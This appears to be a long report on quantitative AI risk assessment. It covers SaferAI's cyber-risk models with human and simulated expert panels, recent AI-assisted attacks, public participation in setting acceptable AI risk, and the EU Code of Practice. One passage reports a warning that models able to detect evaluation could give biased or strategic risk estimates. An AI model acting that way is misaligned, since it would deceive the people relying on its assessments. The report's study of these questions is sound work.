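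They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it makes an increase in risk across most of the nine scenarios weak evidence about cybercrime as a whole.

In the second step, they describe each scenario by four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying these gives the expected yearly loss. In an invented example:

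100 attackers × 20 attempts × 5% × $0.5 million = $50 million

Suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.3, the attempts per attacker by 1.5, the chance that an attempt succeeds by 1.4 and the damage per successful attack by 1.2. The annual loss would be about 3.3 times as high, rising from $50 million to $164 million, even though no single factor rose by more than half. An assessor who considered only the higher chance of success would predict a loss of $70 million.

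SaferAI splits an attack's chance of success into the stages the attack must complete, using a public catalogue of 14 attacker objectives. Experts can estimate a narrow stage more easily than a whole attack, and the stages show where a defence would help most. But more detail can make the model less accurate. If experts picture different ways of completing each stage, their combined estimates may not describe any possible attack.

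The third step is to estimate the baseline, the risk if attackers had no useful AI. The data come from sources such as police, government agencies and security companies. They are patchy because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims may hide attacks to protect their reputations, so a cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model. To test whether a reviewer would catch mistakes, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one review, and the reasons given for them. The expert disputed all three. The test was small and subtler errors might have got through, but other assessors could easily copy it.

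In the fourth step, the researchers chose two sets of test tasks to measure AI capability and link it to the factors. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for an AI system to find, exploit or repair. The researchers took five tasks of increasing difficulty from each set and used the hardest task an AI system can solve to represent its level of capability. Neither set measures how well AI can deceive people, which email fraud depends on.

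### Questioning the experts

Nobody has measured how an AI system that solves a particular puzzle would change the number of criminals or the damage they do. The fifth step therefore relies on expert judgement, collected with a variant of the Delphi technique.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi, a method of surveying experts in several rounds, in the 1950s. Between rounds, a facilitator circulates a summary of the experts' answers and reasons. The summary is anonymous, which makes it easier to disagree with an eminent colleague. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) write in *Scalable Delphi* that a study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. An American risk assessment of five nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and took years.

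SaferAI followed the IDEA protocol, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts make private estimates, discuss them as a group, and then make a second set of private estimates, which the organisers combine. Unlike in a classical Delphi study, the experts talk to each other directly. For every quantity they give four answers:

- their best guess
- the lowest plausible value
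- the highest plausible value
- their confidence that the true value lies between the two

An expert might put the chance of success at 7%, with a plausible range of 4% to 15% and 80% confidence in that range. People who have to produce a range for a fixed confidence level, such as 90%, tend to make it too narrow. Letting them choose the range first and then judge their confidence in it should reduce this bias. SaferAI also gave the experts calibration exercises, and superforecasters led the discussion and questioned the experts' reasoning.

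SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one of nine scenarios, in which criminals use ransomware to lock or steal a small business's data and demand payment. Each expert had to give as many as 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability, with a range and reasons for each, and then review them in a second round. To save time, the researchers skipped any step at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time. The work still took too long for the human panel to cover the other eight scenarios.

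For the other eight, SaferAI used experts simulated by an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers gave the model five invented professional profiles, such as a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them, and asked it for estimates from each point of view. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

### Combining the estimates

In the sixth step, SaferAI combines hundreds of separate estimates into a total using a Bayesian network, the diagram of causes and effects that Beard and colleagues rated among the best methods for existential risk. SaferAI's diagram starts with an AI system's test results, and arrows lead from these to the four factors and to the stages of the attack. Each stage has a probability of success for attempts that got through the previous one. If 40% of attempts get through one stage and half of those get through the next,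 20% get through both. When a new AI system comes out, an analyst can enter its test results and get a new estimate of yearly losses without reconvening the experts.

Each estimate is a range, so the total is also a range. SaferAI calculates it with Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. If a tenth of the results are above $1 billion, the model gives a 10% chance that the expected yearly loss exceeds $1 billion. Multiplying all the highest values would exaggerate the total, because the factors are unlikely to reach their extremes at the same time.

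Drawing all the values from the same expert affects the result. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles each of the four factors and another thinks it changes none of them. If the computer picks one expert for all four factors each time, half the results are 16 times the baseline and half equal the baseline, for an average of 8.5 times. If it picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would be 1.5⁴, or about 5.1 times the baseline, and most results would reflect a view neither expert holds.

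### What the models found

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100% while a quantity has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

Some experts were better than others at judging their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern and found correlations from 0.08 (almost none) to 0.8. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert ignored the baseline. On a panel of nine, one such mistake can noticeably change the average.

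In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in autumn 2025 increased expected losses, with the largest increase in email fraud by amateurs. Expected losses were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both test sets. No single factor drove the increase across all scenarios. The researchers found no clear sign that AI would help ransomware groups move from small companies to large ones, and the results for infrastructure were mixed.

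The two exceptions were espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where expected losses fell. The simulated experts' stated reason was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall came from the way the model handles ranges. For quantities with no upper limit, it calculates the average as:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

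Suppose a baseline estimate has a most likely value of 20 and a range from 10 to 200. Its average is about 48 because the range extends so far above the most likely value. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 25 to account for AI but gives a range of only 15 to 40, the average falls to about 26, even though the most likely value rose. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed lopsided ranges in this way. The falls in two scenarios are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders attackers, and the narrowing may also have understated some of the increases in other scenarios.

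For the small-business ransomware scenario, the researchers could compare simulated experts with human ones. Their probability estimates differed by no more than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these factors, the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more and gave narrower ranges. Human experts became less certain as they considered more capable AI, which is appropriate when judging something nobody has seen, but the simulated experts did not. Since eight of the nine models rely on simulated estimates, the direction of the results is more trustworthy than their size.

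### Whether simulated experts bring different views

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly. Fritz also worked on SaferAI's cyber models, so the two projects are not fully independent. In one test, the researchers hid an AI system's score on a set of security tasks and asked a simulated panel to estimate it from other systems' scores. The panels, run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels' accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed the names of the systems and the tests, which suggests that the panels had been using relevant knowledge.

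These are good results, but predicting one score from similar scores is much easier than predicting how many people will turn to crime. The panels also did worse at expressing uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

The researchers then repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with simulated panels. The table shows the median estimates, after discussion, for an AI that can solve the hardest tasks.

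| Quantity | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives a rough total number of attacks, which rises sixfold for the human experts, about fourfold for GPT-5.1 and almost eightyfold for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5.1, like the model SaferAI used, gave lower figures than the human experts, but Claude Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones, so whether AI estimates are higher or lower than the experts' depends on the model.

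A human panel is useful partly because its members know different things and make different mistakes. Invented profiles reproduce little of this variety. In the first round of the ransomware study, different profiles run on the same AI model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same profile run on different models differed by 4.8 points. After the panelists saw feedback, the difference between profiles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4 points. In another experiment, the researchers replaced five specialist profiles with five identical superforecaster profiles, and the panel's estimates moved by three points or less. Two human panels that had answered the same questions differed by 16.6 points.

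Most of the simulated experts misread a question about the average ransom. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the average payment among them is $550,000, but the wording of the question left unclear whether to include victims who pay nothing. The human experts used the $550,000 figure, as the organisers intended. On each AI model, four of the five simulated experts started from 30% of that, or $165,000. In the Claude panel, the only member to start from the right figure cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after feedback that it was unusually high. The five profiles gave almost no protection against a shared misreading, and the feedback reduced that protection further.

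Human panels can also persuade a member to abandon the right answer. But with the simulated panel, Lorenz and Fritz could read the reasoning behind each estimate, find the ambiguous sentence, reword it and run the study again. All the simulated experts then gave first estimates close to $550,000. Simulation would be a good way to find and correct unclear questions before a human study begins.

Simulating experts with several AI models produces more variety than using several expert profiles, but the variety is not necessarily informative. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which simulated experts answering security surveys, different models rarely gave similar answers, and their answers were no closer to those of human experts. The paper recommends simulation for exploring a subject and suggesting hypotheses, not for replacing experts. *Experts Rise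 Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports a test of simulated debates on 336 short passages that two experts had at first classified differently. The debates reached the experts' eventual joint decision only about half the time, and adding expert profiles did not help.

Organisations that use simulated panels should run them on several AI models and report the spread of estimates made before any discussion, which Lorenz and Fritz consider a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread. They should also treat the answers from ten profiles on one model as much closer to one opinion than to ten. Even with these precautions, a simulated panel does not replace consulting stakeholders. An AI model given the profile of a hospital manager bears none of the losses when a hospital's computers stop working, and its answers cannot establish which losses the hospital would accept.

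Jackson and colleagues also see a problem with using AI systems to help estimate the risks of AI systems. They warn that as models get better at detecting when they are being evaluated, their estimates could become biased or even strategic. Policymakers may also give less weight to simulated judgements, even accurate ones, because software lacks the institutional standing of human experts.

### Limits of the figures

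The nine human experts were a convenience sample, so they may not represent their profession. The model also has limits. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the modellers described the independence of all the parameters as a limiting assumption. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, for example, more criminals will probably attempt them. Ignoring such links tends to make the average loss too low, for the same reason that mixing the two experts' answers gave 5.1 instead of 8.5. Drawing values from one expert at a time captures some of these links, but the computer still draws each of that expert's factors separately. The modellers left out the remaining links because experts would have had to estimate them too, and ten parameters have 45 possible pairs.

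Experts' estimates of average damage may also leave out rare disasters. If 999 attacks in 1,000 cause $1 million of damage and the other causes $10 billion, the average is about $11 million, but an expert who thinks of a typical attack will say $1 million. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate risks of this kind and recommend modelling extreme losses separately. This is the method's most serious limitation for assessing catastrophic risk.

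Other simplifications raise the estimates. The models assume every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI and defenders don't respond to the new threat. If a company's safeguards denied AI help to half the attackers in the invented example, the yearly loss would be about $107 million instead of $164 million. The estimates therefore contain errors in both directions, and nobody knows which are larger.

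The estimates for "current" AI are also out of date. They describe systems that could solve 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced a large advance in AI's offensive cyber capability (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the government's AI Security Institute. An analyst can enter higher scores in SaferAI's network, but only up to the hardest tasks in the two test sets. Once AI systems can solve those, the analyst cannot use the network to distinguish a capable system from a much more capable one.

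Murray and colleagues advise against using the models' exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can still help with relative questions, such as which stage of an attack defenders should work on first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed much the same use of the Reactor Safety Study in 1979.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Real attacks could eventually test the models. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage that doesn't happen, the modellers know something is wrong. By contrast, the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, and a 5% rise would fit that judgement as well as a tenfold one.

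On 3 November 2026 the head of the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. Experts had not yet seen a matching increase in the exploitation of software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said that AI was making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the weaknesses they exploited were not new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

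This agrees with the direction of SaferAI's results, but "a marked rise" is too vague to confirm a particular estimate. In the nine models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for the increase in risk, because the simulated experts expected police attention and a lack of infrastructure to limit attackers. The NCSC emphasises speed, scale and persistence, which suggests that the volume of attacks may matter more than the simulated experts assumed.

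A proper test would need separate counts of attackers, attempts and successes for each type of attack. Murray and colleagues suggest that security firms and large targets such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon may have this data. One of their models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per group will rise by enough that security firms should notice. Proving that AI caused the rise would still be hard, because AI capabilities and attacks are both changing quickly. Controlled trials would give clearer evidence, and the researchers hope to publish predictions before the trials begin.

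### Using more than one model

The 22 experts at the 2026 workshop discussed what would make such models a reliable basis for policy. Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with the Bayesian networks that some of them had proposed for setting risk thresholds. People from both projects wrote the comparison, so it is not independent.

| | SaferAI's scenarios | Networks for setting thresholds |
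|---|---|---|
| Question | How much does AI add to the expected loss from this type of attack? | Has the risk passed a level that calls for action, such as an audit or a pause? |
| What the model represents | The stages of one type of attack | Causes across the whole system, including defences |
| Main difficulty | A few scenarios cover only part of the risk | The number of probabilities grows quickly, and feedback loops need extra methods |

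In a Bayesian network, an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them. Several participants doubted that this much detail was worthwhile with such poor data, because it can make a result look more accurate than it is.

The participants broadly agreed that the field will need several models, both because a model built to show whether a risk has crossed a threshold may be badly suited to comparing safeguards and because comparing models with different assumptions shows which assumptions affect the answer. For example, one model might put yearly losses at $50 million and another at $500 million, while both rank the same three safeguards in the same order. A company could then use the ranking to decide which safeguard to build first without knowing which total is right. The agreement would be weaker evidence if both models relied on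 the same test scores and simulated experts, because they could share a mistake.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging the models, as weather forecasters do, and giving more weight to those that predict better. Forecasters can check their models against the weather every day, but there are no outcomes to check for an AI catastrophe, so experts would have to judge the weights too.

Many workshop participants' concerns were about whether the scenarios covered all of the risk. A set of scenarios, like an incomplete fault tree, works best as a lower bound. It can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptably low. If a regulator set a limit of $1 billion a year and the modelled scenarios added up to $600 million, the company would still have to show that all other scenarios added up to less than $400 million.

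Regulators do not yet have an agreed method for settling these questions. Experts have not agreed on which model structure, such as fault trees, event trees or Bayesian networks, is best for each type of AI risk, and results from groups that use different structures are difficult to compare. Experts also lack a standard for deciding when a model is good enough to use. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, so two companies could use very different methods and both claim to comply.

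## Public participation in judging AI risk

A statistical model can estimate how much AI adds to losses from ransomware, but it cannot determine how much loss a hospital and its patients should have to accept. This is one of the reasons given in the standards for involving stakeholders. People outside an expert panel can contribute knowledge of how harm happens, experience of being exposed to it, and a view on what risk is acceptable. A nurse may know that staff share passwords when the ward is busy, and a patient knows what it is like to have an operation cancelled. Either may think it wrong to impose certain risks, whatever the benefit.

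### Analysis and deliberation

In *Understanding Risk* (1996), a committee of the US National Research Council proposed a way to combine these contributions with scientific work. Scientists usually finished their assessment and then summarised it for officials. The committee called this approach seriously deficient because scientists could spend years on a question other than the one people were arguing about.

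The US government spent billions of dollars studying whether radioactive waste would leak from a proposed storage site under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. But many opponents objected because they thought it unfair to send the waste to a region that had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the country's nuclear test site. Also, no one had fully compared the site with leaving the waste above ground for several more decades, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered acceptably safe.

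A dispute over a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, shows what residents can add to a risk assessment. Officials ran test burns to reduce the uncertainty about emissions, but the controversy grew. Analysts eventually included the risks that opponents had raised about starting up and shutting down the plant and transporting the waste. They never included several other concerns. Residents were already breathing emissions from other factories. Some people feared a new incinerator would encourage industry to produce more waste. Others suspected that by the end of the tests, the owners would have spent so much that the government could not refuse permission, whatever the results.

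The committee's alternative, the analytic-deliberative process, gives equal weight to analysis, which answers factual questions by systematic methods, and deliberation, in which people discuss the questions, the evidence and their values. At East Liverpool, one full cycle might have gone like this:

1. Officials, scientists and residents agree on what the decision is, which options to compare (including having no incinerator) and which harms to study.
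2. Scientists estimate those harms for each option, covering start-up, shut-down and road accidents as well as normal running.
3. All of them discuss the results. Residents point out that the estimates ignore the pollution they already breathe, and scientists explain what they don't know.
4. Scientists repeat the analysis with total exposure to pollution, and the group agrees on a description of the risk that records any remaining disagreements.
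5. Officials decide, and what they learn from monitoring the plant can start another cycle.

Analysis and deliberation alternate in this process, but the National Academies committee did not want to leave analysis to scientists and deliberation to the public. It gives peer review as an example of deliberation among scientists, since reviewers exchange judgements about whether a method was suitable and how far the findings support the conclusion.

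A full cycle is expensive, and the committee thought few decisions needed one. Airlines and cars had become steadily safer while most passengers understood little of the engineering, because people trusted the institutions in charge. The process is for decisions where people are likely to dispute the science, fairness and consent, or basic goals. People are likely to dispute all three in decisions about catastrophic AI risk. But the evidence for the proposal was thin. The National Academies acknowledge that nobody had carefully evaluated the results in many of their examples, and that the field had no clear definition of success.

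### Who to invite

In 2005, the International Risk Governance Council, founded in Geneva in 2003, published a white paper by the sociologist Ortwin Renn that included a scheme for deciding how widely to consult. Under the scheme, participation widens as the problem becomes harder to settle with facts. The scheme was written for risks in general, so the AI examples here are illustrations.

| Main difficulty | AI example | Who takes part |
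|---|---|---|
| None: the risk is routine | Replacing a faulty server | The responsible staff and those directly affected |
| Complexity: causes are hard to trace | How a software failure spreads through a power grid | Also outside experts from several fields |
| Uncertainty: evidence is missing | How soon a model could help a beginner make a pathogen | Also affected industries and interest groups, who discuss how much caution to take |
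| Ambiguity: people disagree about meaning or values | Whether any benefit could justify a risk of extinction | Also the general public |

The scheme uses "ambiguity" in nearly the same sense as Stirling. It saves effort because routine decisions, such as replacing a server, don't need a citizens' panel. But somebody has to classify the problem before inviting anyone, so a company can keep the discussion among experts by describing the release of a new model as merely complex. In the committee's 1996 process, affected people could object to that description because they would already be helping to define the problem.

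### Does participation improve decisions?

The largest collection of evidence comes from environmental policy. *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle, 2002) tested the complaint that stakeholders neglect science and trade technical quality for political convenience. Researchers coded 239 published case studies of stakeholder involvement on more than 100 attributes, including the quality of the outcome and the scientific resources participants had used.

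Most of the cases contained evidence that stakeholders had improved on the status quo, added new information, ideas or analysis, and had adequate access to technical help. Processes that stressed consensus scored higher on quality than those that did not. In the working-paper version, Beierle concluded there was little reason to worry about low-quality decisions.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The case studies had no comparison group of decisions made by experts alone, so a decision that improved on the status quo could still have been worse than one experts would have made. Researchers coded what the writers of each case study had chosen to report, and some of those writers may have wanted the process to look good. Beierle and Cayford, who used the same 239 cases to study wider goals such as resolving conflict and building trust, mention thousands of other cases, and organisers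 probably write up their successes more often than their failures. Good decisions may also have led to consensus rather than the reverse, since people find it easier to agree when a problem has a good solution.

A second review followed in 2008, after three US agencies, responsible for the environment, energy, and food and drugs, asked the National Research Council whether participation achieves what its organisers want, and under what conditions. The resulting report, *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making*, covers assessment, planning and monitoring as well as final decisions. According to *Public involvement usually leads to better environmental decision making* (2008), the panel found that well-managed participation improves decisions and makes them more legitimate to those affected, which in turn makes agencies more likely to carry them out effectively.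 The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Research Council* (2008) quotes the panel's warning that participation done poorly "has done more harm than good".

That finding applies only to "well-managed" participation. If reviewers call a process well managed partly because it ended well, the claim is nearly circular, so organisers should write down what good management means before they start. The finding may also not apply to AI. Goodspeed Update's *Report Finds Public Participation Improves Policy* reports that the panel's chair, Thomas Dietz, explained the value of participation by saying that scientists often have to apply their knowledge to a very local context, where "local knowledge is essential". Nobody has local knowledge of human extinction, but people do have it about steps on the way to smaller catastrophes, such as how a hospital copes without computers or how carefully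 a laboratory checks its visitors.

### Asking what risk is acceptable

Very few AI exercises have asked the public how much catastrophic risk it would accept. Among those of 2025 and 2026, the most direct is an Australian survey of 933 people, the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, summarises the main questions and answers without quoting the wording:

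| Question, in summary | Answer |
|---|---|
| How safe should AI be? | 94% expected it to match or exceed commercial aviation |
| Would you support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% would |
| Would you support a 50-year delay? | A majority would |
| Would you accept a 1% catastrophic risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer? | Half would not accept even that |

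The trade-off questions are much more useful than a question about worry, because people had to weigh the danger against a delay or a benefit. But the answers do not imply a single acceptable level of risk. Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, so a 1% risk is 300,000 times higher. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample wanted AI to be as safe as flying but did not reject a 1% chance of catastrophe when the reward was large enough. Some may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, and others may have taken "as safe as aviation" to mean "very safe".

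Aviation kills about 150 people a year, so the "4,000 times" in the title implies about 600,000 deaths a year, or roughly the "5 Dreamliners" a day in Noetel's illustration. The comparison apparently spreads a small chance of an enormous disaster into a steady yearly toll, much as Kent turned the collider limit into 120 expected deaths. The calculation is legitimate, but people may feel quite differently about daily plane crashes and a 2% chance of one global catastrophe by 2100. *Australia's AI safety gap* does not say that the survey changed any decision. The Australian government had recently announced plans for an AI safety institute, while its Productivity Commission still wanted AI-specific regulation to be a "last resort".

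The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that tries to bring public opinion into AI development, surveys people every other month through an AI-assisted interface that also collects their reasons. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports on a round about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Nearly half of the respondents wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held the builders primarily accountable. The eighth round asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how to share the wealth from AI (the project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*).

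These results show whom people would hold responsible and on what terms they would use AI, but not what probability of catastrophe they would accept. In *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project describes its work as putting global public input into AI development, and concedes that those overseeing AI have limited "usable leverage". The test of that work would be whether it changed a decision about catastrophic risk, and the project's published results do not identify such a decision.

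Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a slower method, the Deliberative Poll. Participants answer a survey, read briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared their answers with those of control groups, which helps separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news. At another Stanford forum, on AI agents, participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks but became more open to medical and financial uses if these came with safeguards (Stanford FSI). Neither event dealt with catastrophe, but an organiser could use the same method to ask about it.

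In a seven-country experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents to choose between hypothetical rules that put either innovation or safety first, relied on either public or private bodies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Varying all three features at once lets researchers work out how much each one matters to people. The paper concludes that present policies often differ from what the public prefers. A similar experiment on catastrophic risk could vary the probability of catastrophe, the length of a delay and the benefits.

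### Polls that measure worry

Opinion polls get more attention than any of these exercises, but most measure whether people are concerned about a risk, not whether they would accept it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival from future AI. People can accept a risk that concerns them, as most drivers do, or feel calm about one they would refuse if asked.

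People who think a catastrophe is likely may still not treat it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all those polled named AI as one of their two top issues. The rest may doubt that politicians can prevent extinction, or may have more pressing problems, so the poll doesn't show that they would accept it. In experiments at the University of Zurich, headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of one, but they remained much more worried about present harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

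Audience surveys are even less informative. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about a book Soares co-wrote, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They asked how likely extinction or severe disempowerment would be if AI development continued unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The respondents had chosen to attend, and they were asked to estimate a likelihood, which is what the public is least equipped to judge.

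### Objections and replies

Most people lack the technical knowledge to judge how an AI model might escape control, which is a good reason not to use a public vote as a forecast. It is a weaker reason not to ask the public about values, because computer scientists have no special authority on values and the organisers of a deliberation can provide expert help, as they did in most of Beierle's cases. People also have a claim to be consulted because they are exposed to the risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, found that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, while developers and governance bodies bore the most responsibility for dealing with them.

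Without public participation, only a few people would decide whether to accept the existential risk from AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that they will probably be political leaders and heads of AI companies, and that their public appearances and careers point to an unusually low aversion to such risk. That judgment of their character is speculative, but even if they are as cautious as anyone else, competition gives them a reason to accept more risk than the public would.

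The objection about wording is harder to answer. The forecasting tournament's organisers found that the public's estimates of extinction risk can fall enormously when a question asks for odds instead of a percentage. Question order can also matter. When YouGov compared two polls about AI ending humanity, they differed mostly in what people had been asked earlier. One listed AI beside eight other possible causes of extinction. The same number can also mean different things to different people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI laboratory, while almost nobody would board a plane with that chance of disaster.

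Organisers can measure whether wording changes people's answers. They could offer half the sample a cut in risk "from 5% to 0.5%" and the other half a cut "from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200". If support is 80% in both halves, the preference is probably real, but if it drops to 50% in one, neither result should be used to set a regulation. People's choices between two policies are likely to be more stable than their answers about what probability is acceptable, and discussion gives them time to notice when their answers conflict.

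Companies may also consult for show. The 2008 panel, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2008), called one misuse of participation "counterproductive in the long run" and said that agencies must be committed to using the process to inform their actions. The panel also considered the power to define the questions critical. A company could ask which safeguards people prefer and never ask whether it should train the model. Timing matters too, as the residents of East Liverpool saw. A developer that consults the public after spending billions on a model has a strong reason to ignore an unwelcome answer. A commitment to publish the results and respond to each recommendation by a fixed date would make a sham consultation easier to spot, though it would not force the company to agree.

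At present, a lack of consultation may be more common than sham consultation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0% for consultation on acceptable risk because it found no evidence that the company had asked either the public or regulators. Meetings of specialists are no substitute for consulting the public. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on two workshops with people from universities, industry, civil society and government. That mix is useful for drafting limits, but it is not a sample of the people who would live with them.

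People abroad and future generations are the hardest to represent. Australians answering a survey cannot consent on behalf of Indonesians. The global dialogues do better, but the Collective Intelligence Project has described a round as having 1,000 participants from around 70 countries, or about 14 per country on average. That may be enough to describe world opinion roughly, but not to find out what people in most individual countries think.

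No sample can include people who have not been born. Organisers can ask all participants, or a few panel members, to speak for them, but nobody can check whether they do it well. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, because when one person dies, children and others carry on. A question about a personal danger such as flying therefore cannot replace a question about extinction.

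### Dividing the work between experts and the public

One answer to several of these objections is to let experts estimate how likely a catastrophe is and have the public help judge how much risk is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes such a division for high-risk AI systems. A public process first sets an acceptable failure rate, δ, and engineers then test whether the system meets it. According to the paper, neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves can set δ, and no major jurisdiction has yet taken this step.

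Suppose the public accepts one serious error in 10,000 cases from an AI system that sorts emergency patients. If the test cases are independent and representative, about 30,000 cases in a row without such an error would show with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit. The public can choose the limit without knowing statistics, and the engineers cannot quietly loosen it. Catastrophic risk cannot be tested this way, because nobody can run 30,000 trials of a possible extinction, so expert judgement has to replace the test.

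Expert estimates of risk also depend on value judgements. The 272 experts in the Delphi study estimated the chance of "catastrophic outcomes", such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of such an outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. Grouping a $100 billion loss with a million deaths is a value judgement, like those built into a risk matrix. Many members of the public would disagree with it, and if they set a risk limit with mass death in mind, that limit would not be comparable with these estimates.

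Expert forecasts also influence what risks the public will accept, because acceptance depends on the benefits people expect, and a promise of 20 more years of life is an expert forecast. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that asking "How safe is safe enough?" requires a trade-off between risk and benefit that society accepts, and that discussions of AI governance have largely left this out. Without such a trade-off, developers can use the terms of safety engineering to describe limits that nobody else has agreed to.

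The division is still worth keeping as a rule about who leads, as long as each group can question the other's work. A public panel could first decide which outcomes to count and compare. Experts would then estimate them and report their disagreements, and the panel would set a limit after hearing the assumptions behind the estimates. If the limit fell between the experts' estimates, as it easily could with the two camps in the 2023 collaboration, the panel would also have to decide how cautious to be.

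## The European Union's Code of Practice for the most capable models

ISO, IEC and NIST offer voluntary advice to organisations of every kind, while the European Union has written more specific rules for companies that build the most capable AI models. Its AI Act requires these companies to assess certain large-scale risks. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes how, naming methods for some steps and outside participants for others. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act since 2 August 2026, so companies now have a legal reason to follow the Code's advice.

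### The law behind the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to test the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code gave OpenAI's o3 as an example in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

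A risk is systemic under the Act if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. An engineered pandemic would qualify, but a much smaller harm could too, such as discrimination repeated across thousands of products.

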